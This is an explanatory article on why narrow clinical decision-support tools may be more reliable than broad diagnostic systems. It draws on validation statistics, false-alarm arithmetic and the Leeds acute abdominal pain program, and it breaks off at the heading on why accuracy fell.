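# Why narrow clinical decision-support tools may be more reliable than broad diagnostic systems

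## What makes a clinical tool narrow or broad

A clinical decision-support tool is software that uses a patient's data to give advice on their care. Doctors and engineers have built such tools since the 1950s. Some only issue reminders, and others estimate risks. *Evaluation Framework for Successful Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* counts programs that help doctors diagnose as one subset of these tools. Some in the field have long argued that software that advises on one decision is more reliable than software that tries to diagnose whatever a patient may have.

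IDx-DR is a narrow tool, and DXplain is a broad one. IDx-DR checks people with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. An operator photographs the retina and uploads the pictures. The software then either reports more than mild retinopathy and recommends referral to an eye care professional, or reports a negative result and recommends screening again in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018). DXplain lets a doctor enter almost any symptoms, signs and laboratory results, and returns a ranked list of diseases that might explain them. Its knowledge base covers more than 2,400 diseases and more than 5,000 findings, according to Massachusetts General Hospital's *Using decision support to help explain clinical manifestations of disease*.

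IDx-DR is a narrow tool. Its makers built and tested it for one decision, whether to refer a patient, and its inputs and outputs are fixed. DXplain is a broad diagnostic system because it suggests diagnoses across many diseases and kinds of patient.

### How scope varies

Most tools fall somewhere between narrow and broad, and scope has more than one dimension. In a review submitted to a journal in December 1978, Rogers, Ryack and Moeller compared 58 diagnostic programs by the number and type of diseases and findings, and by the source of the patients used to test them. Four differences matter most for the argument about reliability: how many inputs a tool takes, how many answers it can give, which patients it is for, and whether it advises or acts.

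Inputs are harder to count than they look, because a tool like IDx-DR needs only retinal photographs but its software processes each one as a very large set of numbers. The National Academy of Medicine's *Meeting the Moment* (2022) describes an autism diagnosis aid from the company Cognoa that combines a questionnaire for parents, behaviours identified in videos of the child, and a questionnaire for the clinician. Hospital programs that warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may draw on blood results, admission notes and pharmacy notes. Each of these programs still answers a single question, so a tool can have broad inputs and a narrow output.

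IDx-DR and DXplain differ most in how many answers they can give. Pople (1982), in *Heuristic Methods for Imposing Structure on Ill-Structured Problems*, observed that designers of diagnostic programs often treated diagnosis as a choice from a fixed set of alternatives, where the doctor either has enough data to choose or must gather more. A program built on that view has a closed list of answers and cannot correctly classify a patient whose condition is not on it. Both tools have closed lists, but DXplain's is far longer. IDx-DR has no answer for glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, so a person with diabetes and early glaucoma would still receive one of its two usual results. Glaucoma in that person's photograph would be an off-task finding, which is something medically important in the data that the tool was not designed to look for.

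A tool's maker usually declares which patients it is for. Regulators review a medical device against its intended use, which is the maker's statement of what the device does, which patients it is for, and who may use it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) document *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* gives the tool's intended use as helping health care providers detect more than mild retinopathy in adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with retinopathy. Cognoa's autism aid is for children from 18 months to five years old.

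A tool's breadth is separate from whether it advises or acts, and the narrow tool, IDx-DR, has more authority than the broad one, DXplain. The National Academy of Medicine distinguishes assistive tools, which leave a person some part in the analysis and the decision, from autonomous tools, which work without human involvement. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* classifies IDx-DR, by then renamed LumineticsCore, as autonomous because the system alone makes the diagnosis. Massachusetts General Hospital warns doctors against using DXplain as a substitute for their own diagnostic decisions.

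Some tools can be classed as either narrow or broad. The textbook chapter *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2003) describes PEIRS, a laboratory program that wrote interpretations of ten kinds of test, from thyroid function to glucose tolerance. It produced 80 to 100 reports a day, about a fifth of its department's output, with an accuracy of about 95%. PEIRS could be considered a fairly broad program, but it could also be considered ten narrow ones, since each report started from a known test with a known set of results.

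### Specialised does not mean narrow

In *Medical diagnostic decision-support systems*, Miller (1994), a physician who had helped build programs for general diagnosis, asked researchers to distinguish those programs from systems for diagnosis in specialised domains, such as the interpretation of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). He noted that researchers tend to think of general-purpose consultation programs when they hear the phrase "medical diagnostic decision-support systems". The distinction mattered because people in the field often said that no diagnostic system was in widespread use. Miller agreed that no single system was, but held that diagnostic systems as a class, many of them simple, were by then ubiquitous.

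Miller's distinction between general and specialised systems is similar to the distinction between broad and narrow tools, but not identical. He grouped systems for general diagnosis together "no matter how broad or narrow their application domains". He would presumably count a program as general if it suggested diagnoses for sick newborns from any mixture of findings, despite its small population. Specialised systems seem to differ in their task, which is to interpret one sort of data. An electrocardiogram program does this, though it may choose among dozens of readings of the same trace.

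The meaning of "specialised" has since moved further from "narrow". As recently as 2022, the National Academy of Medicine described AI diagnostic tools in general as systems for a single, predetermined task. A specialised tool is built for medicine or one branch of it, but it may still answer thousands of different questions. Large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text and can answer open-ended questions, have made such tools common. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) compared one of them, OE, with three general-purpose models on questions from a live clinical system. Practising US physicians, who didn't know which system had written each answer, rated OE's answers as more accurate, more useful and better sourced. This is evidence for building a tool for medicine, but it doesn't directly show whether building a tool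 for one decision helps, because OE had to answer whatever the doctors had asked.

AI systems can also be classified by how developers train them. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) call a system task-specific if its developers trained it on examples of one task with known correct answers. They call it general-purpose if it learned from broad data, for instance by filling in missing words, and can then be used for many tasks. A general-purpose model stays general-purpose under their definition even after further training for one prediction. A language model tuned to output only "refer" or "do not refer" would therefore be general-purpose by training but narrow in use, and its use is what matters for the argument about clinical tools.

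### Measures of reliability

For this argument, a tool is reliable if it performs as well on new patients and at new sites as it did in testing, and if its users know in advance how it can fail. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a more general definition from an international standard, the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". Scope matters here because somebody has to write those conditions down, and for IDx-DR they fit into one sentence.

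Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value measure how well a test or tool distinguishes people who have a condition from people who do not. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, which is often what a doctor who sees a warning most wants to know.

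Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* gives an example with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. Such a test might be used on 1,000 patients in a specialist clinic, where half have the disease, and on 1,000 in a screening clinic, where 5% have it.

| Clinic (1,000 patients each) | Ill, flagged | Ill, missed | Well, flagged | Well, not flagged | Positive predictive value |
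|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist clinic, 500 ill | 450 | 50 | 100 | 400 | 450 of 550, or 82% |
| Screening clinic, 50 ill | 45 | 5 | 190 | 760 | 45 of 235, or 19% |

The test is the same in both rows, but staff in the screening clinic see more than four false alarms for every true one. They may come to ignore the warnings, including the true ones, a tendency known as alert fatigue.

The table assumes that a test's sensitivity and specificity stay the same when it moves from one clinic to the other. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats them as stable for practical purposes but cautions that study design and the make-up of the population can change them. Developers therefore need to check. Internal validation tests a model on the population that supplied the data for building it, for example by holding back some of the patients. External validation tests it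 on patients from another place or a later period. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that a favourable external test cannot prove that a model works everywhere, and that researchers should measure performance across many sites and over time. This applies to narrow tools as much as to broad ones.

### The argument in five claims

*Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits, 1987), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, examined why computers had not yet changed diagnosis and presented much of the case for narrow tools. Later writers added points about testing, law and doctors' habits. The combined argument consists of five claims.

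1. A narrow tool has fewer variables to handle. Schwartz and colleagues recalled that researchers of the 1960s had tried flow charts, algebra, pattern matching and decision analysis on diagnosis, and that each had little or no practical value "except in extremely narrow clinical domains". A field such as internal medicine was, in their view, so broad and complex that rules could hardly capture it. With one decision to support, a developer can hope to list everything that matters to it.

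2. A narrow tool behaves unexpectedly less often. Schwartz and colleagues had expert systems in mind, programs that reason from knowledge written down by human specialists, often as if-then rules. Each rule looks independent, but the rules interact, and the person who writes them has to foresee how every rule will affect every other. As the subject widens, new rules interfere with old ones in ways that are hard to predict and hard to repair. The few medical uses that the article credited to rule-based systems were limited ones, such as the evaluation of lung-function tests. The article also reported that these interactions troubled even fairly small programs, so on its account a small subject eases the difficulty without removing it.

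3. A narrow tool is easier to validate. Wang and colleagues give three reasons, which they apply to task-specific AI of every sort. The task itself tells evaluators what to measure. Evaluators can mark out in advance the inputs that the system will meet. And different teams can repeat the same test and compare results. A general-purpose model offers no such target, so evaluators fall back on collections of sample questions that often look little like the work people give the model. Broad programs of the older type pose a related problem. DXplain returns a ranked list, and a ranked list has no single sensitivity or specificity, so a tester must first decide how far down the list a correct diagnosis still counts.

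4. A narrow tool is easier to regulate. An intended use of one sentence tells a regulator which patients a trial must include and which errors to count. Wang and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model is a poor target for rules, because its many uses have little in common except technical properties such as the model's size and the computing power behind it. Those properties are easy to measure and often say little about harm. Rules written around them come out "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". The remedy they propose is to regulate particular uses, which amounts to asking for a defined scope even where the underlying model has none.

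5. Doctors accept a narrow tool more readily. Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, blamed the poor uptake of diagnostic expert systems partly on the ambitious model of decision support that early developers had adopted. They were revising their own views, formed on INTERNIST-1, a program for the whole of internal medicine. The National Academy of Medicine adds a practical reason: the early programs stood apart from hospital record systems, so doctors had to type in long lists of data that the hospital already held. Laboratory programs asked for nothing of the kind, since the test results were already in the machine and the interpretation arrived on the printed report. Hoffer, James and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and medical diagnosis*, still found that computer-based diagnostic systems had made no major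 impact on practice. Acceptance is a different thing from reliability, however, and a sound tool can sit unused. Miller warned in 1994 that proof of a system's performance would not guarantee its acceptance, because social, cultural and financial matters counted for as much as the technology.

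## The argument for narrow tools, with numbers

### Combinations of findings

The argument that a narrow tool benefits from handling fewer variables depends on how quickly combinations of findings multiply. If each finding is either present or absent, two findings allow four combinations, three allow eight, and n allow 2^n. Ten findings therefore allow 1,024 combinations, and thirty allow about a billion. A test on 10,000 patients could include every combination of ten findings several times. With thirty findings, the same test would include only about one combination in 107,000, even if every patient had a different combination.

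Statisticians call this the curse of dimensionality. Each input is a dimension, and each added dimension enlarges the space of possible patients until a fixed number of real patients covers little of it. *Precision medicine and the cursed dimensions* (Barbour, 2019) gives the example of a patient with ten independent risk factors, each found in one person in ten. The chance that any given earlier patient had the same ten is 1 in 10 billion.

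*Digital medicine and the curse of dimensionality* (Berisha, Krantsevich and colleagues, 2021) calls the empty regions blind spots. Its example is a tool that detects mild cognitive impairment from speech. If only the variety of a person's vocabulary matters, a modest number of recordings covers the range well. If the density of information in the speech also matters, the same recordings may include nobody who has a rich vocabulary but conveys little. Two models can then perform equally well on the recordings but give opposite answers for such people, and neither developers nor users can know which model is wrong until after release.

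Real patients don't spread evenly over the possible combinations, however, which makes the problem less severe. A common depression questionnaire asks about nine symptoms, which allow 512 combinations, and 382 of those are enough to reach the usual threshold score. In *Understanding symptom profiles of depression with the PHQ-9 in a community sample*, Núñez, Delgadillo and colleagues (2024) found only 167 of these combinations among 2,023 Chilean adults who had reached the threshold, and eight combinations accounted for 55.6% of the people. In *A cluster-based approach for integrating clinical management of Medicare beneficiaries*, Egan, Sutherland and colleagues (2019) note that patients in Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for older people, had more than two million distinct combinations of conditions. They sorted 44,645 of these patients into 13 groups with similar illnesses.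 This is weaker evidence, because their method puts every patient into some group and they chose 13 partly for convenience.

Clustering still leaves many rare symptom patterns. *Does One Treatment Fit All?* recorded 19 symptoms in about 900 people with depression around the time of a birth, and found 365 combinations. Of these, 237 occurred in only one person each, which is more than a quarter of the participants. A tool could do well on the common patterns and remain almost untested on people like these.

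The figure of 2^n is also a worst case, because it describes a model that must learn every combination separately. Most models assume that findings contribute in some regular way. Berisha and colleagues note that for the simplest of these, which add up a weighted score, the number of patients needed grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* gives a realistic example, a model with six inputs for patients who may have deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg. The calculated minimum was 266 patients, 48 of them with a clot. Six yes-or-no inputs would allow 64 combinations, more than the number of patients with a clot. On the same formula, a thirty-input model of equal accuracy would need about five times as many patients, even though thirty yes-or-no inputs allow millions of times as many combinations.

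Some narrow tools, like IDx-DR, have many inputs, and the problem can return for them. The speech tools that Berisha and colleagues examined mostly assess only whether a person's cognition is impaired, but their developers often extract hundreds or thousands of features from recordings of a few dozen or a few hundred people. Across 51 such models, larger studies tended to report lower accuracy, probably because small studies give scattered results and journals publish the favorable ones. In one project on diagnosing depression from brain scans, accuracy ranged from 51% to 79% across test sets of 100 people. The claim about variables is therefore strongest for tools like the six-input clot model and much weaker for narrow tools that analyze images or sound.

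### Variables left out

Using fewer inputs can also make a tool less reliable. Suppose that, among patients with a swollen leg, 40% of those who have had recent surgery have a clot, and 10% of the others do. A developer builds a tool that records only the swelling, at a hospital where half of these patients have had recent surgery. The tool will estimate a 25% risk for every patient, which is too low for the surgical patients and too high for the rest. At a clinic where one patient in ten has had recent surgery, the true average is 13%, but the tool will still report 25%. A tool that also recorded recent surgery would have given correct risks in both places.

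Berisha and colleagues recommend choosing a small set of inputs based on existing medical theory, and preferring measurements that change with the disease but stay fairly stable from day to day. This works when the important inputs are already known, but it doesn't settle which of several reasonable models to trust. In the clot example, models with similar overall performance gave very different predictions for individual patients, even though they all addressed one narrow question.

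### Training on many tasks

A developer who is short of cases can also train one model on many tasks, since tasks often share structure. A program that looks for pneumonia on a chest X-ray and one that looks for fluid around the lungs must both locate the lungs and distinguish normal tissue from abnormal. Suppose a model has 1,000 adjustable numbers for this shared work and ten more for each finding. A developer who trains it for one finding must set 1,010 numbers using only the cases of that finding. Training it for fifty findings requires setting 1,500 numbers, or 30 per finding, using all the cases together. Cases of common diseases then help the model with rare ones.

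Berisha and colleagues recommend a related method, transfer learning, as a remedy for the curse of dimensionality. The developer first trains a model on a large collection of recordings or images without diagnoses, which are easy to obtain, and then adjusts it on a small collection with diagnoses. *Volumetric Radiology AI in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 publications on AI for three-dimensional scans. It reports that older models, trained for one output each, often failed on other tasks and didn't necessarily work at other hospitals. Newer models learn general features of anatomy that developers can reuse.

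This weakens any argument that a narrow tool needs narrow training. The benefit of training on several tasks depends on how much they have in common, since unrelated tasks may compete for the same model parameters. The size of the benefit has to be measured, for example on medical images.

### Cases needed for validation

Broad training doesn't reduce the work of testing, because each answer that a tool can give needs its own confirmed cases. Malhotra and Indrayan (2010), in *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity*, give the usual formula for sensitivity:

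cases needed = 1.96² × Se × (1 − Se) ÷ L²

Se is the sensitivity the researchers expect, L is the margin of error they will accept, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. Estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points requires 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.0025, or 139 people with the disease. Halving the margin of error quadruples the number. Other methods give somewhat larger figures. *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria*, a guide to evaluating tests for an inherited enzyme deficiency, lists 158 cases for the same sensitivity and interval width.

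Researchers who recruit patients without knowing who is ill must divide the number of cases they need by the prevalence to get the sample size. To find 139 cases, they need about 2,800 patients at a prevalence of 5% and about 1.4 million at 1 in 10,000. They need far fewer patients at a decision point where the disease is common. *What is the significance of a new breast mass* was designed to estimate a sensitivity of 95% to within 5 points, which takes 73 cancers. About 20% of the patients referred to the researchers' centre with a new breast mass had cancer, so 365 patients were enough. In a population where 1% had cancer, the same estimate would have taken 7,300.

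Testing a broad diagnostic system requires confirmed cases of every disease on its list. At 139 cases each, DXplain's 2,400 diseases would require about 334,000 cases, many of them of diseases that an ordinary hospital seldom sees. Researchers can avoid screening millions of people by collecting known cases from specialist centres, but those patients often have more advanced or more typical disease, which may be easier for a system to recognise than the disease in a family doctor's patients. However, a broad system can require fewer test patients overall for common diseases. A single group of 2,800 unselected patients is enough to test it on every disease with a prevalence of 5% or more, whereas the makers of separate narrow tools might each recruit their own group.

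A tool that makes no errors in testing may still make errors in use. If it errs with probability p, the chance that it makes no error in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* sets this chance at 5% and solves for p to find the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with no errors. This rate is close to 3 ÷ n, an approximation known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications. A tool that makes no error in 300 cases could therefore still have an error rate of about 1%. If those cases were split evenly among 30 diseases, each disease would have ten, and ten cases without an error are compatible with an error rate as high as 26%, by the exact formula.

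By these calculations, a narrow tool is easier to validate, but many developers don't validate theirs well. Most clinical prediction models estimate the chance of one outcome. According to *powerROC* (2025), researchers have produced hundreds of them for conditions such as heart disease and COVID-19 but validated few. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, found that many existing validation studies are too small to give reliable answers. They advise researchers to calculate the sample size for the particular model and setting instead of using a rule of thumb. Reporting guidelines now require authors to justify the size of a validation study.

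The calculation also applies to only one population at a time. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) separates how a model will perform in the population it was developed in from how it will perform in the outside population it was tested in, two questions that researchers often merge. Its method is to divide the outside patients into subgroups and interpret the results differently for each question. *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, a 2026 review of models that handle both images and text, recommends that developers validate their models externally and report results separately by site, device, patient group and disease prevalence. For a model with ten tasks and four subgroups, 139 cases for each combination of task and subgroup would come to 5,560.

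### False alarms

Each added finding also adds a chance of a false alarm in a healthy patient. At a specificity of 95%, a healthy person has a 95% chance of passing one test and, if the errors are independent, a 0.95 × 0.95 chance of passing two. The chance of at least one false alarm over N tests is therefore 1 − 0.95^N. The last column of the table shows how specific each test would have to be to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%.

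| Independent tests | Healthy patients with at least one false alarm | Average false alarms per healthy patient | Specificity each test would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 95% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5 | 99.5% |
| 25 | 72% | 1.25 | 99.8% |
| 40 | 87% | 2 | 99.87% |
| 100 | 99% | 5 | 99.95% |

Jørgensen and Lind (2022), in *Blood tests*, apply the formula to laboratory panels, because laboratories usually set a test's normal range to include 95% of healthy people. Family doctors in the Copenhagen region can order a dementia panel of 25 tests, or a panel of 40 for vague symptoms, with a few clicks. The 72% and 87% in the table are upper limits for these panels, since blood test results partly depend on one another. In *Pretest expectations strongly influence interpretation of abnormal laboratory results and further management*, patients of 87 primary care doctors had a mean of 9.9 tests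 each, and 64% had at least one abnormal result. Some of those patients were ill, so the 64% includes more than false alarms, but the doctors had rated the probability of disease as low for 43% of them.

Replacing a broad system with many narrow tools doesn't remove these alarms. If a hospital runs a hundred narrow tools on every patient, each with a specificity of 95%, it will flag 99% of healthy patients at least once, just as one system with a hundred outputs would. Cancer and infection screening already works this way, with a separate test for each disease. *Estimating the lifetime risk of a false positive screening test result* (White and Algeri, 2023) assumes independent errors and estimates that a healthy woman who follows US screening guidelines has an 85.5% chance of at least one false positive in her lifetime, and a healthy man 38.9%. Repeating one test can have the same effect.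 *The cumulative false-positive rate in colorectal cancer screening* modelled a stool test every two years from age 50, with a specificity of 98%, and found that about 18% of people without the disease would have a false alarm by age 74. At a specificity of 95%, about 40% would.

*Estimating the Burden of False Positives and Implementation Costs* (Madhavan, Hackshaw and colleagues, 2025) compared narrow and broad testing in a model of 100,000 US adults aged 50 to 79. One scenario added ten blood tests, each for one cancer (seven for men, since some of the cancers affect mainly women). The other added a single test for the same ten cancers.

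| | Ten single-cancer tests | One multi-cancer test |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cancers found | 412 | 298 |
| False alarms | 93,289 | 497 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.44% | 38% |

Most of the broad test's large advantage on false alarms comes from the model's assumptions. In the model, each narrow test has a false-positive rate of 11%, about that of mammography, and the broad test has a rate of 0.5%. Developers of narrow tests could match the broad test by setting each test's specificity to about 99.94%, though they would then miss more cancers. GRAIL, which sells a multi-cancer test, paid for the study. A false alarm from a broad test may also take more work to resolve. *Blood-Based Multi-Cancer Early Detection Tests (MCEDs)* points out that when doctors find no cancer in the organ that the test indicated, they still have to examine others. The comparison does show that the developer of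 a broad test can set one strict threshold for all the cancers it covers, while the makers of separate tests usually each choose their own.

The number of false alarms also depends on how a system reports its results. A program that names only the most probable disease on its list, as the Leeds program for abdominal pain did, can be wrong at most once per patient, however long the list is. False alarms add up when a system can raise a separate warning for each disease, no matter how many companies built it.

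### Prevalence and the choice of decision point

Narrow tools avoid many false alarms when doctors use them only on patients who have some reason to be tested, because the disease is more common among those patients. A tool with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% flags 90% of ill people and 10% of well people, so a warning multiplies the odds of disease by nine. At a prevalence of 1%, a warning raises the odds from 1:99 to 9:99, and the positive predictive value is 8%. At a prevalence of 30%, it raises the odds from 30:70 to 270:70, and the positive predictive value is 79%.

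| Prevalence | Patients needed to find 139 cases | Positive predictive value at 90% sensitivity and specificity | Specificity needed for half of warnings to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | about 460 | 79% | 61% |
| 5% | about 2,800 | 32% | 95.3% |
| 1% | about 13,900 | 8% | 99.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1.4 million | 0.09% | 99.991% |

Choosing patients among whom the disease is more common therefore makes a narrow tool easier to validate and its warnings more useful. A broad diagnostic system gets less of this benefit because most diseases on a long list are rare in any group of patients. It still gets some, because doctors tend to consult it about puzzling patients, who are more likely than others to have a rare disease. It can also take prevalence into account when it ranks diseases, if its figures match the place where doctors use it.

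Selecting patients who are more likely to have the disease makes a negative result much less reassuring. About 1 in 22 patients whom the tool doesn't flag has the disease at a prevalence of 30%, compared with about 1 in 900 at 1%. The benefit also depends on somebody continuing to select the patients. If a hospital takes a tool that doctors had used on patients with a 30% chance of disease and runs it automatically on every admission, at a prevalence of 1%, eleven of every twelve warnings will be false.

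## The Leeds program for acute abdominal pain

In the early 1970s a group at the University of Leeds, led by the surgeon F. T. de Dombal, built a computer program to help diagnose patients who arrive at hospital with sudden abdominal pain. The program was narrow, with only seven possible answers. It did very well in the hospital where the group developed it but much worse in most others.

### Why the group chose abdominal pain

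The group studied emergency patients whose pain had started within the past week. Doctors must decide quickly whether to operate on these patients, and both an unnecessary operation and a delay in a necessary one can harm them. *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain* (Liu, Wyatt and colleagues, 2006) reports that 1.7% of patients with a burst appendix die, compared with 0.3% of those whose appendix has not burst. Yet in up to a quarter of operations for such pain, surgeons find nothing that needed surgery.

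De Dombal's group chose acute abdominal pain for several reasons. It was common, with 304 cases in a single surgical unit in less than a year. A few diseases accounted for most cases. Doctors usually diagnosed it from symptoms and physical signs, without lengthy laboratory tests. Surgeons usually settled the diagnosis at the operation, so testers could check the program's answer. Doctors also needed help, since the diagnosis on admission matched the final one in only 44.8% of cases.

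Six of the program's seven possible answers were diseases: appendicitis, an inflamed gallbladder, a blocked small bowel, pancreatitis, a perforated ulcer and diverticular disease (inflamed pouches in the wall of the colon). The seventh was non-specific abdominal pain, mostly pain with no apparent cause. A doctor filled in a form with 36 items, such as the patient's age, the site of the pain and the bowel sounds. A research assistant typed them in, and the computer printed a probability for each answer. The group had first checked whether different doctors recorded each item in the same way. According to Hasman's *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, the group dropped the items on which doctors differed widely and defined the rest precisely.

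### Bayes' rule with independent findings

Bayes' rule is a formula for updating the probability of a disease when new findings come in. For each disease, the Leeds program started with the share of earlier patients who had it, then multiplied that share by the proportion of patients with the disease who had each finding on the form. It then divided each disease's product by the sum of all the products, so that the probabilities added up to 100%.

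Suppose that a patient can have only appendicitis or non-specific pain, and that the doctor records three findings. With illustrative figures, the calculation is:

| | Appendicitis | Non-specific pain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of earlier patients | 40% | 60% |
| Have pain in the lower right abdomen | 80% | 40% |
| Have rebound tenderness (pain when the doctor's hand lifts off) | 70% | 20% |
| Have lost their appetite | 75% | 50% |
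| Product of the four figures | 0.168 | 0.024 |
| Probability | 87.5% | 12.5% |

The multiplication is correct only if the findings are independent within each disease. Among patients with appendicitis, for example, those with rebound tenderness must be just as likely as the others to have lost their appetite. This assumption greatly reduces the data the program needs. If all 36 items were yes-or-no findings, the program would need 252 proportions for its seven answers. Without the assumption, it would have to account for 2^36 combinations of findings, about 69 billion, for each answer.

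Findings in real patients often occur together. Irritation of the abdomen's lining can cause both rebound tenderness and guarding, a tensing of the abdominal muscles. If every patient with one also had the other, guarding would add no information. The program would still multiply by 70% and 20% a second time, raising the probability of appendicitis from 87.5% to 96%.

Liu and colleagues note that this double counting makes predictions overconfident, but it seems to have done little harm to the choice of diagnosis, because the right disease can still rank first. In *The Relative Accuracy of a Variety of Medical Diagnostic Programs*, Todd and Stamper compared several methods on 1,270 cases of abdominal pain of suspected gynaecological origin. Methods that allowed for links between findings were not significantly more accurate. The independence assumption is therefore unlikely to explain much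 of the program's later trouble in other hospitals.

### Results in Leeds

During 1971 the group entered the details of 304 patients into the program, using what the registrar, a surgeon in training, had recorded on first seeing each one. The doctors treating the patients did not see the results. The program's most probable answer matched the final diagnosis in 279 patients, or 91.8%. The most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 242, or 79.6%, even though that doctor often saw the patient hours later, when the signs had become clearer.

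The program and the senior doctors differed most on appendicitis. The program identified 84 of the 85 cases and wrongly diagnosed it in six patients with non-specific pain. The senior doctors identified 75 cases and made the same mistake with 27 patients. The results for rarer diseases are much less certain. Only four patients had diverticular disease, and a reasonably precise estimate of sensitivity requires 139 cases.

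The program's proportions came from real patients' records, collected in large surveys. Some researchers at the time believed that doctors could estimate the proportions instead. The group compared the two approaches on 472 patients, and Hasman reports that the program did significantly worse with the doctors' estimates. Liu and colleagues list two sets of results from this study. The program identified 120 of 121 cases of appendicitis in one and 111 in the other, and the better result presumably belongs to the version that used real records. Much of the program's advantage therefore seems to have come from its data.

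De Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks reported in 1974 that the doctors also improved during the trial. The share of inflamed appendices that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4%, and unnecessary operations became much rarer. After the trial closed in August 1972, both rates returned towards their earlier levels. The group suggested that doctors had benefited from constant feedback and the discipline of recording findings for a computer.

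### Patients outside the closed list

Ten of the program's 25 failures in the 1971 trial did not result from its calculations. For two patients, the doctors could not agree on the findings, so the group had no data to enter. The other eight needed urgent surgery for conditions that were not on the program's list, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst or a perforated bowel cancer.

A closed list of diagnoses is risky because the program makes their probabilities add up to 100% even when the patient's condition isn't on the list. A woman with a bleeding ovarian cyst might have all three findings in the example above. The program would give her an 87.5% probability of appendicitis, and the printout would not show that both listed diagnoses were wrong.

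Leaving out the ten patients raises the program's accuracy to 94.9%, or 279 of 294. The group reported this figure but considered it unrealistic and preferred 91.8%, since a hospital cannot know in advance that its patients will have only the listed diseases.

How often a closed list leads to a wrong diagnosis also depends on where doctors use it. Liu and colleagues note that acute abdominal pain has more than 1,000 causes and give the mix of diagnoses in three groups of patients. The last column of the table assumes that the program would still correctly diagnose 94.9% of patients whose condition was on its list.

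| Patients | Condition on the list | Expected overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted directly to a UK surgical ward (552) | 96% | 91% |
| Admitted through a UK emergency department (991) | 88% | 84% |
| Hospital admissions worldwide (10,320) | 83% | 79% |

The emergency department figures would be 94% and 89% if urinary problems counted as non-specific pain, as some did in Leeds. Even so, a program that was equally accurate everywhere on its seven diagnoses could lose up to 12 percentage points of overall accuracy because of differences in the patients.

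Hasman reports that the Leeds program performed worse when its scope grew to include gynaecological disorders, indigestion and other conditions. This is direct evidence for the narrow approach because it compares the same program before and after broadening. De Dombal concluded that such systems should deal with a single area of medicine and, where possible, a single clinical problem.

Doctors had to decide which patients were suitable for the narrower program, and that could be difficult. Wilson, Wilson and colleagues (1977), in *Diagnosis of acute abdominal pain in the accident and emergency department*, studied 1,537 patients who came to the emergency department in Leeds with apparent acute abdominal pain. They had to exclude 341 (22%). Some had been in pain for more than a week, and others had a different condition that explained the pain or had no pain when they arrived.

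### Tests in other hospitals

The largest test of the program involved more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients in eight British centres. Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, compared results before the system was introduced with results afterwards. The first doctor to see the patient diagnosed 45.6% of cases correctly before and 65.3% afterwards. Among patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix had burst fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Unnecessary operations fell from 313 to 174 a year. Deaths fell from 1.20% to 0.92% of patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

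These gains came from a package that included the forms, the program and, for some doctors, feedback on their performance. In the centres that compared the parts, initial accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7% with forms alone and to 64.8% with forms and computers, so more than half of the improvement came with the forms. Part of the improvement came from doctors recording a diagnosis more often. The first doctor recorded none for 14% of patients at baseline, which counted as an error, and for only 2% in the test period.

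The program's own answers were right in 68.2% of the 5,739 cases where the researchers had both its answer and the final diagnosis. Accuracy rose to just over 70% when they added cases that doctors had thought too obvious to enter, but this was more than 20 percentage points below the result in Leeds. Liu and colleagues also object that the results should not have been pooled, because the eight centres followed different protocols and designs and were, in their view, eight separate studies.

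Results were worse at three Scottish hospitals, where Sutton tested a program for acute abdominal pain and an amended version of it on 6,962 cases (*How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, 1989). The original was right in 48% to 59% of cases, depending on the hospital, and the amended version in 56% to 62%. Clinicians were right in 65% of cases at every hospital. Sutton concluded that programs based on Bayes' rule had no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain.

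That conclusion may be too strong for appendicitis. In the results from Sutton's work that Liu and colleagues analysed, the program identified 444 of 547 cases of appendicitis and the doctors identified 442. However, the program wrongly diagnosed appendicitis in 555 of the 4,451 patients without it, compared with 423 for the doctors. On the disease that mattered most, it was therefore slightly worse than the doctors and lacked the clear advantage it had shown in Leeds.

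### Why accuracy fell

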